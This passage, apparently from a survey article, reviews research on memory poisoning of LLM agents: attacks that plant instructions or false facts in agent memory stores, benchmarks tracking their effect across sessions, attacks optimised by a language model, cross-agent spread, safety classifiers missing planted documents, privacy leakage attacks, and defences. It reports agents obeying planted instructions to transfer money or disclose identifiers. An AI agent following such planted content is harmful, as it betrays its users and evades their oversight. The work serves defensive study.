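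Replacing any one of ShadowMerge's three stages with a simpler version reduced the average follow rate from 0.913 to between 0.540 and 0.567 on a smaller sample of 30 attacks. Rewording the attacker's message before storage left the average at 0.913, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the false relation.

The graphs in these tests were very small. Raising the number of background conversations to 40 left the follow rate at 0.900, but 40 is still far below the 2,000 entries in the MemPoison tests. The agents also had instructions to use relevant evidence from the graph, which would have made them more likely to follow it.

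Mem0's open-source package no longer includes the external graph store, so the attack matters most for older installations and other graph systems. ShadowMerge scored 0.80 with the tool agent on Graphiti, Zep's graph framework, compared with 0.92 on mem0 for the same cases.

A check for contradictions might not have helped. The check in mem0's published graph design marks the older relation as invalid, so in the Northgate example it would invalidate the true account number and leave only the attacker's. Luo and colleagues recommend recording who wrote each relation and checking whether that person has the authority to change it, but they did not test this.

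### Attacks that make answers worse

Some attackers may only want the agent to become unreliable. Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on A-Mem and mem0 in *ER-MIA*, using the LOCOMO conversations. They planted entries that resembled the true ones, so that a search for a true entry would also return a false or useless one. The attacker knows the earlier conversations but not the later questions, much like a member of a shared chat.

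The table shows how far the average F1 score for word overlap fell with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, answering the questions.

| Planted entries | A-Mem | mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful instructions to deny a fact | 27.1% | 71.5% |
| Claims that nothing is known about the topic | 13.9% | 72.9% |
| Direct contradictions | 10.1% | 50.1% |
| Misspelt versions of true entries | 9.1% | 44.3% |
| True entries with their words shuffled | 6.3% | 38.4% |

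Combining two kinds of entry cut mem0's score by 87.6%, from 23.60 to 2.87 out of 100. Claims that nothing is known still lowered its score by more than 70% with two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-oss 20B.

Piehl and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the questions but not the earlier conversations. With Llama, planting one false answer for each question reduced mem0's score by 44.1% and A-Mem's by 40.2%, so A-Mem's advantage mostly disappeared.

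Raising the number of retrieved entries from 10 to 20 improved mem0's score from 23.60 to 26.14 without an attack, but lowered it slightly, from 11.31 to 11.15, with contradictions planted in the store. The first ten results already included at least one planted entry for 99.8% of questions, so retrieving more gave the model little chance of avoiding them.

The shuffled entries make no false claims, but they cut mem0's score by more than a third. They may have crowded true entries out of the search results. Piehl and colleagues also suggest that mem0's 2025 update step may have changed or deleted true entries when similar text arrived. Counting the true entries left after the attack would distinguish between these explanations, which the scores can't do. The difference matters because only crowding out is still possible in current versions of mem0.

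Researchers also disagree about how realistic the attack is. Wang and colleagues include ER-MIA among the studies that often assume direct writing to memory. Piehl and colleagues state that their entries used the same route as legitimate ones, with no special access. The high retrieval figures show that the planted material reached the store in some form, and mem0 stored nearly all the plain false statements in the MemPoison tests. The number of planted entries is harder to defend as realistic. The method plants at least one entry for each true entry it targets, so an attacker trying to damage the whole memory would have to add about as many entries as the store already held.

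## Benchmarks that follow planted content over many sessions

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted an entry and then sent requests chosen to retrieve it. A real user moves on to other work, and the agent keeps adding to its memory. Whether the planted entry still does harm ten or fifty sessions later depends partly on how the store has changed since.

### Why one session is not enough

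Tests of indirect prompt injection usually end with the task in which the attack occurs. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, for example, put hostile text in the result of a tool call and check whether the agent obeys it in the same session. Dash and colleagues point out that such tests can't detect memory poisoning, because its effect comes in a later session. An agent passes if it reads a hostile email and finishes its task correctly without being diverted, even if it has saved the email's claim as one of the user's preferences. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of delayed attack "sleeper memory poisoning".

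A study involving the University of Calgary examined such delays in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks. One of the two researchers describes it in an article from The Conversation, republished by Stuff. The attacks were of four kinds: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. A tester who judged each step separately could miss backdoor and slow-drift attacks, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks made the agent's behaviour look worse, then better, before they succeeded, so a tester who stopped when the agent seemed to have recovered would have recorded a failed attack.

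The article supports running longer tests, but it gives no success rates and doesn't name the models or memory systems, so it doesn't show how common delayed effects are.

### What a realistic test needs

A longer test can still be unrealistic if the researchers make the attacker's work too easy. Four conditions matter most:

- *A working memory system.* The system itself has to extract, store and retrieve the planted content.
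- *A populated store.* Planted entries have to compete with the ordinary entries that an agent collects over weeks of use.
- *Later tasks outside the attacker's control.* The user's next requests may have nothing to do with the planted entry, and the follow rate should include them.
- *A check on ordinary usefulness.* An agent that stores nothing is safe from memory poisoning but has no memory. And if an attack stops the agent from doing its job, the user will probably notice.

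The test also needs a comparison with memory that nobody has attacked. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that harmless entries from earlier tasks can affect an agent's behaviour on later, unrelated ones. Without the comparison, a tester might blame an attacker for a problem that harmless entries caused.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) sensibly proposes that an attack succeeds only if the planted content changes the agent's observable behavior, such as its answer or its choice of tool. Storage and retrieval rates help locate a failure, but a high retrieval rate alone doesn't prove that the attack succeeded.

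Few benchmarks meet all these conditions. *AgentLAB* (2026) covers long attacks in 28 environments with 644 test cases, but memory poisoning is only one of its five kinds of attack. Yang and colleagues add that earlier benchmarks mostly keep the memory system fixed and vary the attack or the model, so they can't show how much the choice of memory system matters.

### Two sessions: MPBench

MPBench adds one session to the usual test. In the first session, the agent comes across the planted text while doing an ordinary task. A language model then checks whether the memory store contains an entry with the same meaning as the attacker's instruction. In the second session, the agent receives a related request, and a language model judges whether the agent's response reflects that instruction.

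Dash and colleagues built 3,240 such cases to cover their six classes of attack and tested OpenClaw and Hermes with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The follow rates in the table include only cases where the agent had stored the planted content.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed once stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
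| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Fact injection | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill insertion | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The gap is much wider than one would expect from the storage rates alone.

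Dash and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents to how readily each one writes and retrieves memories. Hermes has looser rules for saving and condensing memories, and it loads its memory in every session, while OpenClaw has to search its own. They conclude that the features that help an agent on long jobs also make it easier to poison.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The two agents differ in many other ways, and nobody ran Hermes with OpenClaw's retention policy to see whether its storage rate would fall. Without a separate retrieval rate, we also can't tell whether OpenClaw failed to follow stored entries because it never searched its memory or because it read them and ignored them.

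Dash and colleagues also report that attacks with recognisable wording worked better on OpenClaw than attacks without it. This holds on average, but OpenClaw stored false precedents, which have no such wording, more often than explicit commands.

All the results come from one model, which is a serious limit. When Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes with four other models, its storage rate ranged from 20% to 100%. Another limit is that the email, Slack and web cases simulate delivery, so the agent doesn't have to find the hostile text with a tool. This helps the attacker, but the warning attached to the text may help the agent.

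MPBench tests a planted entry with a single related follow-up request. This can show that the entry survives into another session, but not how often it would affect someone in normal use, who might go on to do twenty unrelated tasks.

### How MemoryDojo works

MemoryDojo follows an agent through whole series of tasks, which Yang and colleagues call trajectories. Each task is a separate session with a fresh context window, and only memory and the state of the applications carry over. The tasks come from AgentDojo and cover four domains: office work, travel, banking and messages on Slack. The benchmark has 155 trajectories in three groups:

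- 93 stay within one domain and last 3 to 35 sessions.
- 31 mix all four domains and last 5 to 60 sessions.
- 31 repeat the mixed trajectories after the memory system has processed about 50 earlier conversations.

Yang and colleagues replayed the tasks in sequence to make sure that no task made a later one impossible, for example by deleting a file.

The attacker adds text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and controls nothing after that. The attack's goal varies by domain. In banking, for instance, the attacker wants the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account, and in travel, to recommend the Riverside View Hotel. The user's later requests are the benchmark's ordinary tasks.

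These goals are instructions the agent could carry out at almost any time. But a false account number for Northgate Supplies matters only when an invoice from Northgate arrives, and using it then would look like normal work. MemoryDojo's rates therefore shouldn't be applied to planted facts of that kind.

At the start of each session, the memory system retrieves entries and the benchmark adds them to the request. When the session ends, the memory system receives a record of it that includes the tool results, so the attack has a good chance of reaching mem0's extraction model. An application that passes on only the user's messages and the agent's replies would filter out more of the planted content.

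Yang and colleagues ran five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna both as the agent and for any writing that the memory system needed:

- *A-Mem* saves each session as a note, links it to related notes and may revise older ones. It returns five notes, including linked ones.
- *Graphiti* saves each session as an episode and extracts relations from it. It returns ten relations but not the episodes.
- *Letta*, which grew out of MemGPT, keeps a small core memory that the agent always sees, and returns five results from each of two searchable archives.
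- *Mem0*, in its ADD-only version, extracts facts and returns 20 of them.
- *Memora* extracts facts but links them to the original episodes, and can return both.

The comparison is between complete systems with different search limits, so it can't separate the effect of how a system stores information from the effect of how much it returns.

### Persistence and propagation

Planted content can reach a later session in two ways. In *persistence*, the system retrieves an entry written in the session where the attack occurred. In *propagation*, the system writes the planted content into a new entry or a harmless existing one after that session, then retrieves it.

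For each later session, let o be 1 if the system retrieves at least one original planted entry, and 0 otherwise. Let d be 1 if it retrieves at least one later copy, and 0 otherwise. If N is the number of sessions that retrieve planted content of either kind, three shares describe where that content came from:

persistence only = Σ o(1 − d) / N

propagation only = Σ (1 − o)d / N

both = Σ od / N

The three add up to 100%. For mem0, they were 78.11%, 0.87% and 21.02% in the basic test within one domain. Most sessions that retrieved planted content therefore retrieved only the original entry, but about one in five also retrieved a later copy.

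With ADD-only extraction, these copies must be new entries. If the agent retrieves the instruction to transfer $10 and obeys it, the session record will contain the transfer, and mem0 may extract it as something the agent did. The next search can then return both the instruction and an apparent precedent for following it. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved entries out of the session record, so retrieving an entry doesn't by itself create a copy.

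Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look more established, so the agent follows it more often. They found more copies in the tests where agents obeyed more often. But obedience also creates copies, so it could be the cause of the extra copies rather than the result. Deleting the copies during a run while leaving the original would help to separate the two explanations.

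### What the five systems did with one planted text

The table gives the results for trajectories within one domain. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain version of the attack and the second is for a version that a language model optimised for that memory system. The storage column gives a share of runs. The next three columns describe later tasks, and the last gives the share of runs in which the agent followed the planted content at least once.

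| System | Storage rate | Retrieval rate | Followed when retrieved | Follow rate | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.92% / 97.85% | 89.84% / 93.37% | 23.39% / 47.13% | 21.02% / 44.01% | 45.70% / 70.97% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% / 100% | 33.43% / 30.61% | 23.21% / 30.41% | 7.76% / 9.31% | 24.73% / 30.11% |
| Letta | 98.92% / 95.70% | 64.88% / 72.21% | 23.59% / 64.06% | 15.30% / 46.26% | 16.67% / 50.54% |
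| Mem0 | 60.75% / 77.42% | 56.70% / 71.65% | 13.93% / 29.33% | 7.90% / 21.02% | 14.52% / 39.78% |
| Memora | 97.85% / 98.92% | 86.18% / 92.81% | 23.65% / 32.07% | 20.38% / 29.76% | 38.71% / 66.67% |

For mem0 and the plain attack, the follow rate is the product of the two rates before it:

56.70% × 13.93% ≈ 7.90%

Out of 1,000 later tasks, mem0 would retrieve planted content in 567, and the agent would follow it in 79. This calculation omits the storage rate because the retrieval rate already includes runs in which mem0 stored nothing. Wang and colleagues measured much higher rates on mem0, but those aren't comparable because they counted only requests containing a trigger the attacker had chosen.

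Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the planted text. Yang and colleagues suggest that its extraction step loses some information. Mem0 usually retrieved the text once it was stored. Dividing the retrieval rate by the storage rate gives about 93%, although this is only an estimate because longer runs count for more in the retrieval rate. The average run in this group has fewer than nine sessions, so 20 search results probably cover much of the store.

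Graphiti stored the text in nearly every run but retrieved it on only a third of later tasks. In one banking run, it saved the attacker's exact words in an episode, but its search returned only relations, none of which contained the instruction.

Memora's links can undo this protection. In one run, the search results contained only harmless facts, but one of them was linked to the episode with the planted text, and Memora added the whole episode to the agent's context. A developer who keeps original conversations to prevent extraction errors, as MemMachine does, should therefore check what other text enters the context with them.

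With the plain attack, Letta's agent followed the planted text on 15.30% of later tasks and in 16.67% of runs, so it must have followed the text on most later tasks in the affected runs. This fits Letta's design, in which the agent sees a core memory in every session. In A-Mem, the harm was spread over many more runs.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agent, judged whether planted content was present in the store and in the search results. It also counted fragments, so some of the gap between how often the agent retrieved planted content and how often it followed it may come from text too incomplete to follow. The follow rate is easier to trust when the goal is a specific tool call, such as a payment, than when a judge has to decide whether an answer recommends a hotel. Dash and colleagues also used a model as judge in MPBench, but they compared a random sample of its decisions with human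 decisions and report that the two agreed.

### Optimised attacks

To produce the stronger version, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the attacker's goal, a description of the memory system and a general account of the domain. Sol wrote candidate texts, and the team tested each chosen candidate on practice tasks that used different tools from the benchmark's. Sol then received feedback on how often the agent had followed the text and whether the attack had failed at storage, retrieval or the final step, and wrote a new version. The final version was the one with the highest follow rate among those that still let the agent complete enough of its practice tasks.

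On mem0, every step improved for the attacker:

71.65% × 29.33% ≈ 21.02%

More than half of the increase came from the agent obeying more often, and the rest came from better storage and retrieval. For A-Mem and Letta, storage hardly changed, and nearly all of the increase came from the agent obeying more often.

Optimisation also increased propagation. After optimisation, 46% of the mem0 sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved a later copy, with or without the original. Deleting only the original entry would leave those copies in place.

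The optimised attacks show most clearly why testing a single session is not enough. On mem0, the agent immediately obeyed the plain text in 20.97% of runs, but the optimised text in only 9.68%. From that result alone, a tester would have judged the optimised text about half as dangerous, but on later tasks the agent followed it nearly three times as often as the plain text.

With mem0 as the memory system, the model that obeyed the optimised text more often immediately obeyed it less often on later tasks. GPT-5.4-mini obeyed it immediately in 64.52% of runs, but only 1.97% of the time on later tasks. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rates were 9.68% and 21.02%.

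GPT-5.4-mini isn't necessarily a safe choice, since its follow rate with Memora was 48.66%, the highest of any model and system tested. The texts had been optimised against Luna, which may partly explain Luna's high rate on mem0. The other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, had follow rates of 16.22% and 6.63% on mem0, although both stored the planted text in more than 90% of runs. Yang and colleagues changed the agent's model and the memory system's model together, so the results can't show which of the two caused the differences in follow rate.

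The agent also completed fewer tasks correctly with the optimised text than with the plain text, which a user might notice. The share fell from 69.46% to 53.67% on Letta and from 76.66% to 71.77% on mem0.

### A memory that already holds conversations

The third group of trajectories tests the agent with a memory that already holds conversations. Before the first task, each memory system processed between 38 and 62 conversations, about 500 messages in all, from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term memory for chat assistants. The agent then worked through the same mixed tasks as in the second group. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for a memory that started empty and the second is for one that held the conversations.

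| System | Retrieval rate | Follow rate | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 69.99% / 37.98% | 8.24% / 4.66% | 46.77% / 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% / 5.32% | 2.73% / 1.54% | 25.00% / 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% / 7.94% | 14.29% / 0% | 37.90% / 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% / 19.38% | 6.43% / 2.58% | 32.26% / 21.77% |
| Memora | 74.42% / 44.18% | 8.44% / 5.32% | 60.48% / 45.16% |

Mem0 stored the planted text in 47.58% of runs, about as often as before (49.19%). But the text was now ranked against facts from 50 conversations for the 20 places in the search results, and its retrieval rate fell by half.

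Mem0's follow rate was only 2.58%, but 21.77% of runs were affected at least once. Yang and colleagues ran each of the 31 trajectories with each of the four attack goals, making 124 runs with about 21 later tasks each. The percentages correspond to 67 tasks in 27 runs, or an average of about 2.5 tasks per affected run.

Which figure matters more depends on the harm. One unauthorised payment or leaked file may be enough to cause serious damage, so a bank would care more about the share of runs affected. If the attacker wants the agent to promote a hotel, each recommendation adds to the effect, so the follow rate is a better measure.

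Both figures are needed. If each task had an independent 2.58% risk, about 42% of runs with 21 later tasks would be affected. The actual share is about half that, because the harm was concentrated in fewer runs, and in many of the others mem0 had never stored the text. The share of runs affected also tends to rise with run length, so a percentage from runs of 20 tasks would probably understate the risk over a year of daily use.

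Letta's results changed most. Its agent followed the planted text more often than any other when memory started empty, but never when memory already held earlier conversations. Yang and colleagues think that existing entries influence what Letta moves into its core memory. Another test supports this. Within one domain, Letta's follow rate was 46.26% when the optimised attack came in the first session and 6.65% when it came halfway through the trajectory. Mem0's rate rose slightly with the later attack, from 21.02% to 25.00%, so attacking early had no clear advantage against Mem0.

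After each run, the agent also answered a question about the earlier conversations in the store, as a test of ordinary memory. Poisoning lowered its accuracy with A-Mem, Graphiti and mem0, but had no significant effect with Letta or Memora. An attack can therefore impair an agent's memory of its user even when the attacker's goal is unrelated to that information.

### From one kind of work to another

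The mixed trajectories also show whether a planted text can affect work in a different domain. An agent might read an instruction to transfer money and carry it out later while booking a trip. With a memory that started empty, mem0's results were:

| Later task | Retrieval rate | Followed when retrieved | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the domain that the attack targets | 45.15% | 38.91% | 17.57% |
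| In another domain | 35.64% | 7.64% | 2.72% |

Mem0 retrieved the planted text only slightly less often when the task was outside the target domain. The text affected those tasks less often mainly because the agent usually ignored instructions unrelated to its task. Yang and colleagues found some effect outside the target domain in every system except Graphiti. With mem0, 13.71% of runs had at least one affected task outside that domain.

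The influence also faded in four of the systems, including mem0, as more sessions separated the attack from the current task. Letta's follow rate stayed at around 15%, even after more than 30 sessions.

MemoryDojo comes closest to shared memory in these trajectories, because work in one domain can affect work in another through a common store. But a single agent does all the work for one user, whereas in the Northgate example the research and payment agents have different tools and instructions, and a page that only Alice's agent has read may harm Bob. MemoryDojo therefore doesn't test whether mem0's identifiers and filters would keep an entry from one person's work out of another's.

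## Experiments on spread and leakage in shared stores

MemoryDojo covers one agent that works for one user. When several users or agents share a store, false content can also spread from one to another, as when the payment agent uses an account number for Northgate Supplies that only the research agent has seen. Private content can leak too, as when Bob asks the team's assistant who is free next month and learns that Alice will be in hospital.

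The two harms need different measurements. A false account number does damage only if an agent uses it, so the follow rate matters most. The entry about Alice is true, but it does harm as soon as Bob reads it.

### Spread from agent to agent

*Agent Smith* (2024), an early study of spread, simulated populations of up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs. All of them ran the model LLaVA-1.5. The study used an image designed to jailbreak the agents, or make them ignore their safety training. An agent that received the image kept it in memory and could pass it on in a later chat.

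Suppose every agent with the image passes it to one new agent in each round of chats. The number of affected agents then doubles each time, and 20 rounds are enough to get from one agent to more than a million:

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Actual spread would be slower, because agents with the image would increasingly meet others that already had it.

*A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (2024) studied the same problem with text. In its simulations, attack methods designed for a single agent succeeded only 32.25% of the time in a group of 100 agents. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), the harmful content tended to disappear as it moved through the group, and the researchers countered this by adding text optimised to make agents copy it.

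The agents in both studies kept separate memories, so the attack depended on each agent passing the content on. In a shared store, a single write makes an entry available to every agent that searches the store. We therefore can't predict what would happen in a shared mem0 store from how fast the attack spread in these simulations.

Separate memories don't stop spread altogether. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines an attack that spreads between assistants with private memories only through documents that their users create and share. Lin and colleagues also describe agents that researchers had given harmful goals. The agents saved those goals for later agents to pursue, including agents running a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents used shared files instead.

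### One planted document and three agents

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, tested a store shared by several agents that work for the same organisation. They built it with ChromaDB, a database for embeddings, rather than mem0. One agent retrieves company policies, another summarises the obligations in them, and a third writes a report for executives. After each session, the system saves their output to the store.

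The attacker uploads one document that looks like a compliance policy and leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers in their reports, even though the real rules forbid this. Some versions cite a regulation and name the identifier, while others only describe a procedure that implies it. The store also holds 90 genuine documents, and each agent retrieves the three best matches for its query.

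The team prepared 70 such documents, 50 about financial reporting and 20 about health records. They measured the effect of each as a difference:

effect = (share of outputs with a forbidden identifier when the document is present) − (the same share when it is absent)

The average effect was 0.692 with gpt-oss-20b and between 0.508 and 0.643 with four other models. These averages leave out five documents that had no effect on gpt-oss-20b. Including them would lower that model's average to about 0.64.

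The measured size of the effect depends heavily on how forbidden identifiers are detected. A text search found one in 19.5% of outputs, while a language model judge found one in 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs conveyed the identifier without using the expected words. A report can print a customer's number without the label "customer_id", but the judge may also have counted reports that only discussed identifiers.

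To follow the attack over time, the team ran 14 of the most effective planted documents with four models for 20 sessions, with no further action by the attacker after the upload. By the fifth session, the share of outputs without a forbidden identifier had fallen to 19.3% of its starting level, and it was the same at the twentieth. Without a planted document, that share rose slightly.

This is good evidence that one document can mislead several agents for a long time, but weaker evidence that agents mislead one another. The team selected documents that matched the queries of at least two of the three agents, so most agents could read the false policy directly. The paper's measure of amplification within the group averaged 0.979 after ten sessions, where 1 means no amplification. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since in 58.9% of cases a single agent already produced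 the identifier every time.

The upload also skips extraction, so the document enters the store whole, as it would in an ordinary document collection. Only the agents' later outputs resemble memories an agent has written.

### What the classifiers detected

Ahad and colleagues checked the text with four safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe. The abstract reports no detections by any of them, but the detailed results show this for only two. The table gives the share of checks in which each classifier flagged the text.

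| Classifier | At upload | At retrieval | In the finished report |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 0% to 4.5%, depending on the query | 30% |
| AprielGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AprielGuard's failure is the most serious because its developers trained it specifically to detect memory poisoning. Of the 70 documents, 54 had an effect and passed all four classifiers at every check.

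The official wording seems to explain part of this. When the team rewrote five of the documents as plain orders, such as to include the customer identifier in every export, WildGuard blocked four, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each blocked only one. All four classifiers caught all ten sample entries modelled on MINJA and AgentPoison.

A classifier would also need to know that the company never issued the policy, which the text alone doesn't reveal.

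### Would operators blame the model?

The paper takes its title from a prediction that when agents break a rule and no classifier has raised an alarm, the company will blame the model and retrain it. Because the planted entry stays in the store, the violation will return and the company will retrain the model again.

Ahad and colleagues applied three automated methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure to 64 cases of confirmed harm. The first method attributed all 64 to the model. The second attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third was inconclusive in every case. The abstract reports only the first result. The methods were designed to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step, which is a different task from choosing between model and memory.

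The experiment involved no human operators and no retraining, so the cycle of repeated retraining remains a hypothesis. The paper claims that field data show 31 organisations caught in this cycle, but elsewhere it describes what appear to be the same 31 as companies that planted entries in AI assistants' memories.

Ahad and colleagues also argue, with a proof, that an audit of the model can't distinguish a poisoned store from bad training, because a badly trained model with a clean store could have produced the same record of sessions. This holds if the auditor examines only the model's behaviour. But an auditor could run the same model with an empty store, and if the violations stopped, the store would be the likely cause. The agents' reasoning would also help, since gpt-oss-20b explicitly cited the planted document as its authority in 59 of 65 cases.

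The warning is still useful for a company that tests a model without its memory. The test would find nothing wrong, and the company might keep looking for the problem outside the memory.

### Three defences for the shared store

*Counterfactual composition testing* is a method for finding which entry caused harm after the harm has occurred. It removes one entry at a time, starting with those that agents retrieve most often, and runs the agents three times after each removal. If the harm disappears in at least two of the three runs, the method identifies the removed entry as the cause.

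It found the planted document in 21 of the 24 scenarios where the harm was reproducible, and raised no false alarm in 14 harmless ones. These figures come from the last of six versions of the experiment, after the team had added repeated trials and replaced one document. Two earlier versions each produced one false alarm.

The method could fail if several entries support the same false rule, because removing one leaves the others in place. Agents can add such entries by saving their own reports, much as mem0 stored later copies of planted content in MemoryDojo.

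*Retrieval concentration monitoring* looks for documents that turn up in response to very different queries. For three kinds of query, let dᵢⱼ be the distance between queries i and j, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity. Let rᵢⱼ be 1 if both queries retrieve the document, and 0 otherwise. The document's score is the average over all pairs:

score = (d₁₂r₁₂ + d₁₃r₁₃ + d₂₃r₂₃) / 3

Planted documents scored 1.485 or 1.544 and all eight genuine ones scored 0, so the method separated them perfectly. But the published formula can't produce a score of 1.544, so the software presumably calculates something else. Three vectors are furthest apart on average when they point 120 degrees away from one another, which gives an average distance of 1.5.

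The idea may still work, but eight genuine documents are too few to test it. A real company-wide policy on personal data should be relevant to all three agents, so the monitor would flag it too. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by planting a separate narrow document for each agent.

*Memory-persistent information-flow control* labels every uploaded document as external and stores the label in the database, so it persists after a session ends. FIDES, an earlier defence, lost its labels at that point. When an agent retrieves an external document, the software deletes instructions to include a field or identifier.

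In one test, this defence blocked 107 of 110 attacks, the 97.3% that the paper highlights. A breakdown of another 55 attacks is much less favourable:

| Type of record | Model | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | All five | 24 of 24 |
| Health | Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 7 |
| Health | OLMo-2-7B | 6 of 8 |
| Health | Mistral-7B | 1 of 8 |
| Health | gpt-oss-20b | 0 of 8 |

The label survived in all 55 cases, so the failures came from deleting phrases. Ahad and colleagues think Mistral-7B and gpt-oss-20b inferred the identifiers from medical vocabulary that had accumulated in the store. An attacker could also word the order differently, or rely on an agent to summarise the document. The summary would carry an internal label even though its content came from outside.

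### Contamination without an attacker

A shared store can mislead users even when everyone is honest. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang and colleagues tested this on two agents with different kinds of shared memory. EHRAgent answers questions about health records and stores past questions with the code used to answer them. The other agent works in a simulated Slack workspace and reads the full history of conversations with all its users. Neither agent uses mem0. Both ran on GPT-4o, and each served several users.

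The team wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user but wrong for another. For example, someone compiling a clinical dashboard asks for the most frequent lab tests and wants microbiology cultures to count as lab tests. A later user makes the same request without that condition. If the agent still includes the cultures, it has carried over the first user's convention.

Conventions of this kind change the meaning of a term. Others change a calculation, such as rounding costs to whole numbers, or a procedure, such as leaving out messages with links when counting a user's activity. Yang and colleagues paired each convention with up to three later tasks and ran each pair three times.

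They also tested a simple defence in which a language model rewrote each interaction before the system saved it, keeping the reusable content and removing personal conventions. If the model couldn't separate the two, the system saved nothing. The table shows the percentage of later runs that a convention contaminated, without and with this rewriting. MIMIC-III and eICU are two databases of intensive-care records.

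| Shared memory | Meaning | Calculation | Procedure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| Slack conversations | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |

Rewriting worked well for conversations because the convention existed only in the text. EHRAgent's entries also contain code. The rewriting model might remove the sentence about rounding, but the stored program still rounds, and the agent copies that program for the next user. Procedures were hardest to remove because they affect the whole program instead of a single line.

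Users would often not notice the contamination. On eICU, 98% of the contaminated runs without rewriting ended in a wrong answer and 2% in no answer. On MIMIC-III, whose structure is more complex, 41% of failures produced no answer, which at least alerts the user.

The overall rates of 57% to 71% describe the risk when someone asks a question closely related to the convention, not how often contamination happens in an ordinary week. Yang and colleagues chose later tasks that were related to the convention, and kept only those that the agent completed correctly without it. They measured only contamination, so we don't know how much useful shared knowledge the rewriting removed.

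### Private content in the wrong hands

Leakage becomes easy when an agent searches all users' entries together. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an early attack of this kind. The attacker sends prompts that get the agent to reveal records from its memory, and an automated method adapts the prompts to what the attacker knows about the agent. The target was a single agent whose memory held all its users' records. The paper recommends separating memory by user and session, which would limit the records an attacker could reach.

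MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, examines how such records reach the wrong person. According to Lin and colleagues, it used invented users and traced the disclosure to pooled retrieval, in which a search on behalf of one user returns another's entries. The person asking needs no special access. Lin and colleagues' summary gives no leakage rate, but it identifies three measures that each blocked this path:

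- dividing the store by user;
- filtering the search by the owner recorded with each entry;
- checking the owner of every returned entry before it reaches the model.

Lin and colleagues express the general requirement as a rule. Let R(q, π, M) be the entries that a search of memory M returns for request q from person or agent π. Then

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

The requester must be in the scope of every entry the search returns. This rule covers individual entries, but a summary can combine entries from several people. Lin and colleagues therefore call for the system to check a summary's sources separately before releasing the summary.

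*MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an unrelated paper whose name can cause confusion, studied whether deleted facts remain recoverable from one user's own data. With mem0, direct questions recovered 0.9% of the deleted facts, and a broader test that also used leftover text and images recovered 16.3%. These figures measure incomplete deletion, not leakage between users.

Private content can also leak between agents that serve the same person. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tested this on MIXUA, a memory system for several users and agents. The test had four users and three agents, which ran on different software and models. A user asked one agent to keep certain work details to itself, including a project codename. In 95% of cases where the user later did personal tasks with the other agents, the memory those agents received included at least one of these details. The rate fell to 22% when the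 system also had a scope for each pair of user and agent, which was the right scope for the user's request.

Separating memories doesn't protect against a hostile tool. An agent often has its memory and a list of tools in the same context, so the text the model writes to a tool can include memories. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes SPORE, an attack that uses this route and keeps its influence over the agent across sessions. The attacker needs control of a tool but doesn't have to search anyone's memory. SPORE extracted up to 80.0% of the records with no limit on how often users activated it, and 47.0% after 20 activations. In deployments with several users, the attacker could also link the extracted records to their owners' identities.

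An attacker can learn something private without extracting a record. If Bob suspects that Alice has told the company's assistant she is applying for another job, he only needs to find out whether that fact is in the memory. *MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) presents an attack for this purpose, which Lin and colleagues call MRM-MIA. The attacker asks the agent several questions that might bring up the suspected item and combines the evidence from the responses.

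The attack works with three levels of access. An attacker may see only the agent's answers, may also see the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or may see which entries the system retrieved. Chen and colleagues report that the attack consistently outperformed other methods at all three levels, but that comparison doesn't show how often Bob would reach the wrong conclusion. Results at the lowest level are the most relevant to a shared assistant, because a colleague would normally see only the agent's answers.

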